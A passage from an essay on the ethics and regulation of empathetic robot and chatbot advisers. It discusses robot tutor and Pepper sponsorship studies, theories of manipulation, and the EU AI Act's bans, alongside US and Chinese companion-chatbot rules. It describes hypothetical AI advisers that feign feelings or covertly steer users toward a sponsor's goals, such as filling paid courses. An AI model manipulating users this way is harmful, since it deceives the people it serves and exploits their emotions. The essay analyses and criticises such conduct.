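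John Danaher, another philosopher, replies in *Robot Betrayal* (2020) that this is the wrong thing to worry about. He doesn't think a robot that signals an inner state it lacks is best described as deceptive. He is more concerned about a robot that conceals an ability it has, such as one that turns its head away while still recording, and he calls this betrayal. By that standard, a robot that says it is worried about a student, and then behaves as a worried adviser would, has done nothing very bad. It would be much worse if it said this while its software was secretly steering the student towards something else.

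Human advisers also express warmth they don't feel at that moment. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild described in *The Managed Heart* (1983) how airlines trained flight attendants to do this. Few people think a tired nurse wrongs a patient by sounding kinder than she feels. But the nurse can care about the patient, and she would have to answer to colleagues if she used her kindness to sell him something. A robot can't be held accountable, so responsibility has to fall on the people who deploy it.

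The objection would be much weaker if robots could help people just as well without the pretence. Wright, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fictional vs. Factual Robot Tutor Dialogue Can Shape Child Social-Emotional Learning*, tested this with 52 children aged nine and ten at three Chicago schools. A small robot called Misty, running on a Gemini language model, gave some of them four private lessons each over two weeks, teaching a method for solving problems with other people.

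For one group of children, the robot told the lesson stories as its own experiences and talked about its friends and feelings. For another, it told the same stories about other people and said it had no friends or feelings. Its voice, movements and questions were the same for both groups. The remaining children had only their ordinary lessons.

| Group | Score before (out of 9) | Score after | Average share of the possible improvement |
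|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with invented feelings | 5.7 | 7.2 | 42% |
| Robot without them | 4.7 | 6.9 | 56% |
| No robot | 4.8 | 5.2 | −21% |

(The last figure is negative because a child who starts near the top and slips a little loses a large share of the improvement still available.)

Wright and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that the two robots taught equally well. They planned to call the robots equivalent if the difference was smaller than half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). But the test statistic they report fits a limit of 0.5 on the improvement scale, which is about 1.2 standard deviations. The test fails with the planned limit, because the plain-spoken robot could have been better by as much as 0.9 standard deviations. The data do make it unlikely that the plain-spoken robot was worse by 0.5 or more, which is more useful for the ethical argument.

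The children with the plain-spoken robot also used more of the lesson's ideas when they spoke in the third and fourth lessons, in which children judge possible solutions to a problem. Wright and colleagues suggest that the children may have been too polite to criticise what the other robot claimed to have done in its own life. The researchers found no difference in how close the children felt to the two robots, although they could have missed one with fewer than 20 children in each group.

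This was a study of learning, so it can't show whether invented feelings make people follow advice. The plain-spoken robot wasn't cold, either. It remembered the children's names and what they had told it, and it invited them to talk about their own experiences. Both robots showed interest in the child, but the plain-spoken one did so without pretending to have a life of its own. An adviser could do the same by asking "How are you feeling about the exercises?", which makes no claim about the machine, unlike Pepper's "looking forward to working together."

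### Moving people without giving them reasons

Another objection is that sympathy gets people to act without helping them to judge. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whose work El-Sayed and colleagues use, describes two ways this can happen. An influence can bypass reason, so that the person isn't aware of it or can't assess it. It can also counter reason by stirring a feeling that the person notices but that conflicts with their better judgement. A patient who does ten more wrist turns because it feels rude to stop in front of a friendly robot might be an example of this second kind of influence.

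One argument for empathetic influence is that feelings are often relevant to a decision. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the management scholar Christian Julmi, who argues that taking emotions into account doesn't make a choice irrational. If someone dreads physiotherapy because it hurts, an adviser who ignores the dread leaves out part of the problem.

Warmth can also help people do what they have already decided to do. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that people willingly seek persuasion when they pay for coaching or weight management. When someone wants to exercise but keeps putting it off, encouragement supports their own judgement. This argument applies only to people who hold the goal, though. Some patients in a rehabilitation ward will have thought about the exercises and decided against them, and the designers of a robot for that ward may be tempted to assume that every patient secretly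 agrees with the doctor.

Defenders can add that a cold adviser influences people too. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued in *Nudge* (2008) that there is no neutral way to present a choice, because any arrangement makes some options easier to take than others. There is probably no neutral manner either. A flat voice might put off a frightened patient who would have agreed if someone had asked how they were. This is a good argument against assuming that the neutral robot is harmless, but it doesn't show that every warm manner is acceptable, since designers still choose which manner to use and why.

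The philosopher Michael Klenk also focuses on why someone chooses a method of influence. Most accounts require manipulation to be hidden, but El-Sayed and colleagues note that Klenk offers counterexamples. *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) proposes that manipulators are careless, in the sense that they choose a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see the reasons for acting. This is a demanding standard for empathetic advisers. If a company tested a hundred sympathetic phrases and kept whichever produced the most compliance, its adviser could be manipulative even if every phrase were true and every user knew about the testing.

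### Dependence, and who gains

People may also come to rely on a machine that is always available. Wright and colleagues cite cases in which adults and children became deeply attached to chatbots, with catastrophic results. With a robot exercise coach, a milder problem is more likely, in which users may exercise only when it prompts them. Few people object to the same dependence on human trainers, but human trainers aren't always available. A designer could reduce the risk by having the robot check in less often as the habit forms, although a company that charges by the month has little reason to do this.

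One objection is that the warmth serves whoever deploys the adviser. Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger call designs that exploit people's natural reactions to humanlike machines "dishonest anthropomorphism". Sabour and colleagues' experiment showed that an adviser with hidden aims can steer people's choices. But a deployer's interest isn't always opposed to the user's. For example, a hospital and its patients both save money when the patients recover.

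Three invented cases can be judged partly by asking whose goal the adviser serves, whether people know its aim, and whether it would still influence them if they knew.

| | Water robot | Sales assistant | Study adviser paid to fill courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal? | The student's, if they want to drink more | The shop's, and often the customer's | The university's, and sometimes the student's |
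| Do people know the aim? | Yes, the advice makes it plain | Usually, from the setting | Not unless the adviser mentions the payment |
| Would the influence survive if they did? | Almost certainly | In part | Much of it should not |

The water robot could announce that it asks about exams because students drink more when it does, and most students would shrug. Its concern and its advice point the same way. (If a bottled-water company had paid for the robot, and it recommended one brand, the case would be closer to the sales assistant.)

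Customers expect a sales assistant to sell. A robot in a furniture shop that says "You've been on your feet all day, try this chair" gives a reason the customer can test by sitting down. It would be different if the robot noticed that a customer was upset and chose that moment to recommend an expensive chair.

The study adviser is the worst of the three, even though its wording is the gentlest. A student tells it that they are afraid of choosing the wrong course. It replies that this sounds stressful and that they would feel at home in Business English, which has 40 empty places. The student takes the sympathy as a sign that the adviser is on their side, but in this case the sign is misleading. The course might suit them, but the adviser would have recommended it even if it didn't, because the university has paid for enrolments. If the university paid instead for students who finish the course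 and are glad they took it, the adviser's goal would be closer to the student's.

### When people know who is behind the robot

The third question assumes that people who learn about an adviser's aim will take it into account. Finkel and Krämer (2022), in *The robotic mentalist*, found little sign of this. Two hundred people, 90% of them students, talked to the robot Pepper about someone they wanted to buy a present for. Pepper asked five questions, then recommended the same three vouchers to everyone, for a dinner in the dark, a saltwater bath and a city trip.

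Half of the participants read that a student research project was supporting the robot, Pepper, and the others read that a company selling vouchers was. Pepper displayed the supporter's logo throughout and promised to consider vouchers from other sellers too. When the supporter was the company, Pepper then recommended only that company's vouchers and said they were clearly the most suitable.

Finkel and Krämer also varied how well Pepper seemed to understand what people think. Before the conversation, participants saw picture stories, including one in which somebody moves a muffin while its owner isn't watching. Depending on the group, they learned that Pepper couldn't say where the owner would look for the muffin, that it would wrongly name the new place, or that it realized the owner didn't know the muffin had moved. The researchers expected a robot that understood people to seem more credible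 in general, but less credible when a company was using it.

Neither the mind-reading nor the sponsor made a reliable difference. Intention to buy a voucher averaged about 5.4 on a seven-point scale with the student project and 5.2 with the company. When participants could give up quiz points to get Pepper's hints, 65 did so with the student project and 66 with the company, out of roughly 100 in each group. People did think the mind-reading robot understood their feelings better (3.7 against 3.1 for the robot without mind-reading). This is another experiment in which people noticed a kind of empathy but responded to the advice much as they did without it.

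Most participants (84%) said the robot had chosen the vouchers. This may be why the sponsor mattered so little, since people who think the robot is deciding have no obvious reason to wonder what the company wants.

This was a fairly weak test of whether the sponsor matters, however. Participants rated the company's selfish motives at 4.8 out of 7 and the student project's at 4.3, so they were only slightly more suspicious of the company. About a quarter couldn't correctly name the type of organisation at the end. Nobody spent any money, and the study took place in a university laboratory, where even a company's robot may seem harmless. With about 100 people in each group, the study could also miss an effect much smaller than d = 0.4.

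Even so, it suggests that a logo and a sentence about a sponsor won't protect people much. It also shows why we can't answer the third question just by watching whether people still comply. Compliance after disclosure makes the influence more legitimate only if people considered the aim and didn't mind it, and they may instead have paid no attention. The study adviser would have to say something like "The university pays for each place I fill on this course" when it recommends the course.

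### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break it down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
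3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban does not require anyone to intend the manipulation. The Commission says the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data. This matters for language models, which can produce empathetic language without being instructed to. But if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken proper precautions, the Commission would not consider it covered.

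An adviser's warmth doesn't break the rule by itself. The Commission says lawful persuasion can appeal to "reason and emotions" if the system is open about its objectives, gives accurate information and leaves people free to choose. A company may analyse customers' emotions to support them better if the customers know about it. The Commission calls it manipulation if the company secretly infers their emotions to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

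The condition about harm excludes many cases, because bruises and temporary discomfort don't normally count, while injuries and serious effects on health do. The Commission also considers how many people a system affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the damage can be undone. Two of its examples resemble the advisers in this field. The first is a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission considers it allowed because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit is large. The second is a chatbot meant to promote healthy living that exploits users' weaknesses and gets some of them to exercise too hard without rest or water. The ban applies to it if a heart attack is a foreseeable result, even if the provider didn't intend one.

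So the Act permits some influence that El-Sayed and colleagues would call wrong in itself. The water robot is far from what the Act forbids, and so, probably, is a sales assistant that charms someone into buying an overpriced chair. An assistant that charms them into a ruinous loan might be close. The study adviser would be hard to prosecute for steering a student into one dull evening course, but if it led anxious students to borrow heavily for degrees they would otherwise have refused, the financial harm could be significant.

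Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the same requirement of significant harm. Loneliness isn't listed, but the Commission says that exploiting other weaknesses can fall under the general ban on manipulation.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans misleading and aggressive selling, has a lower threshold. An authority needs to show only that the practice was likely to affect an average consumer's decision, and does not have to show significant harm. The directive is therefore more likely to be used against the sales assistant, or against a study adviser that sells courses for a fee. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that a system outside the Act's bans may still be unlawful under data protection law.

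### Reading faces and reading words

A more specific ban affects robots that detect emotions before responding to them. Article 5(1)(f) forbids AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble justifies the ban on the grounds that such systems are unreliable, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that employees and students are in a weak position to refuse them.

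The wording of the ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission limits the ban to systems that use it, based on the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Biometric data here includes faces, voices, posture, heartbeat and typing rhythm, but not what a person writes. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban differently.

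A university would break the law by installing a robot that studies students' faces during exam season and comforts those who look anxious. The Commission says explicitly that assessing students' well-being does not qualify for the medical exception, and the ban has no exception for students who consent. A robot may detect that a student is smiling but may not infer that they are happy. Tiredness counts as a physical state rather than an emotion, so this ban would not stop a robot from detecting that a student is exhausted and suggesting a glass of water.

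Now suppose that the robot turns speech into text and infers the student's mood from the words alone, as the NAO system did. On the Commission's reading this is probably legal. Its own example is about written text, but a transcript seems no different. If the software also listened for a shaking voice, the ban would apply. (A system built purely for scientific research is exempt from the Act, so the ban is aimed at products and services, not at laboratory experiments.)

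| What the robot uses to infer emotions | At a university or workplace | In a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Face, posture or tone of voice | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Allowed, but the shop must tell customers |
| The meaning of the words | Outside the ban | Outside the emotion-recognition rules |

The law considers where a system is used as well as what it does. People may use a language-learning app at home that reads their emotions, but a school may not require its students to use it. Face-reading systems in shops also count as high-risk, which will bring further duties. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

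Limiting the rules to biometric data makes sense as protection against unreliable face-reading and constant surveillance, but it is poorly suited to preventing emotional influence, because "I'm terrified of failing and letting my parents down" tells an adviser far more than a frown does. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research in which a system was more persuasive when it adapted to users' sentiment, which it detected partly from their words. The study adviser could do everything described above using only text, and the emotion-recognition rules would not apply.

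### Telling people that it is a machine

Article 50 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to follow it. Companies must design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It usually is with a robot like Pepper, but it may not be with a text chatbot that has a human name and says it has had a long day too. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that anyone who uses an emotion recognition system must also tell people about it. Telling them does not make a use legal if Article 5 bans it.

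This duty answers only one of the ethical objections. It stops people from mistaking the adviser for a human, but it doesn't require telling them who pays for it or what it is designed to achieve. Finkel and Krämer's Pepper could have satisfied Article 50 without mentioning the voucher company. Tomaino and Jung's experiments also showed that knowing an adviser is a machine doesn't necessarily make people more careful.

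### Empathy standards and companion laws

In 2024, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7014, a standard that sets out ethical practices for designing and using systems with "emulated empathy". It covers systems that can identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotional and cognitive states, including a robot that reads only words or one like Pepper that delivers sympathetic lines from a script. The standard is voluntary, so companies can legally ignore it unless a contract or regulation requires them to follow it.

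In the United States, lawmakers have concentrated on chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, defines an AI companion as a system that, among other things, remembers earlier conversations and asks users unprompted questions about their emotions. Operators must remind users at the start, and at least every three hours in a long conversation, that they aren't talking to a human. They must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

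California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide. If they know a user is a child, they must also remind them every three hours to take a break. An earlier version would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people coming back, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill.

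A coach that messages someone for months, remembers their bad knee and asks how they are feeling could be a companion under these laws, but a robot that gives one talk about water is not a companion under either. Both laws exempt chatbots that companies use only for customer service, and that exemption would probably cover the sales assistant. Where the laws apply, they deal with crises and with users mistaking the machine for a person, but they don't stop a companion from using a friendly relationship to recommend a product.

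In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. The draft forbade providers to make dependence a design goal or to use emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. It applied regardless of how the system detected the emotion, so an adviser that used a student's fear of failure to fill a course could break such a rule even if it had read only the student's messages.
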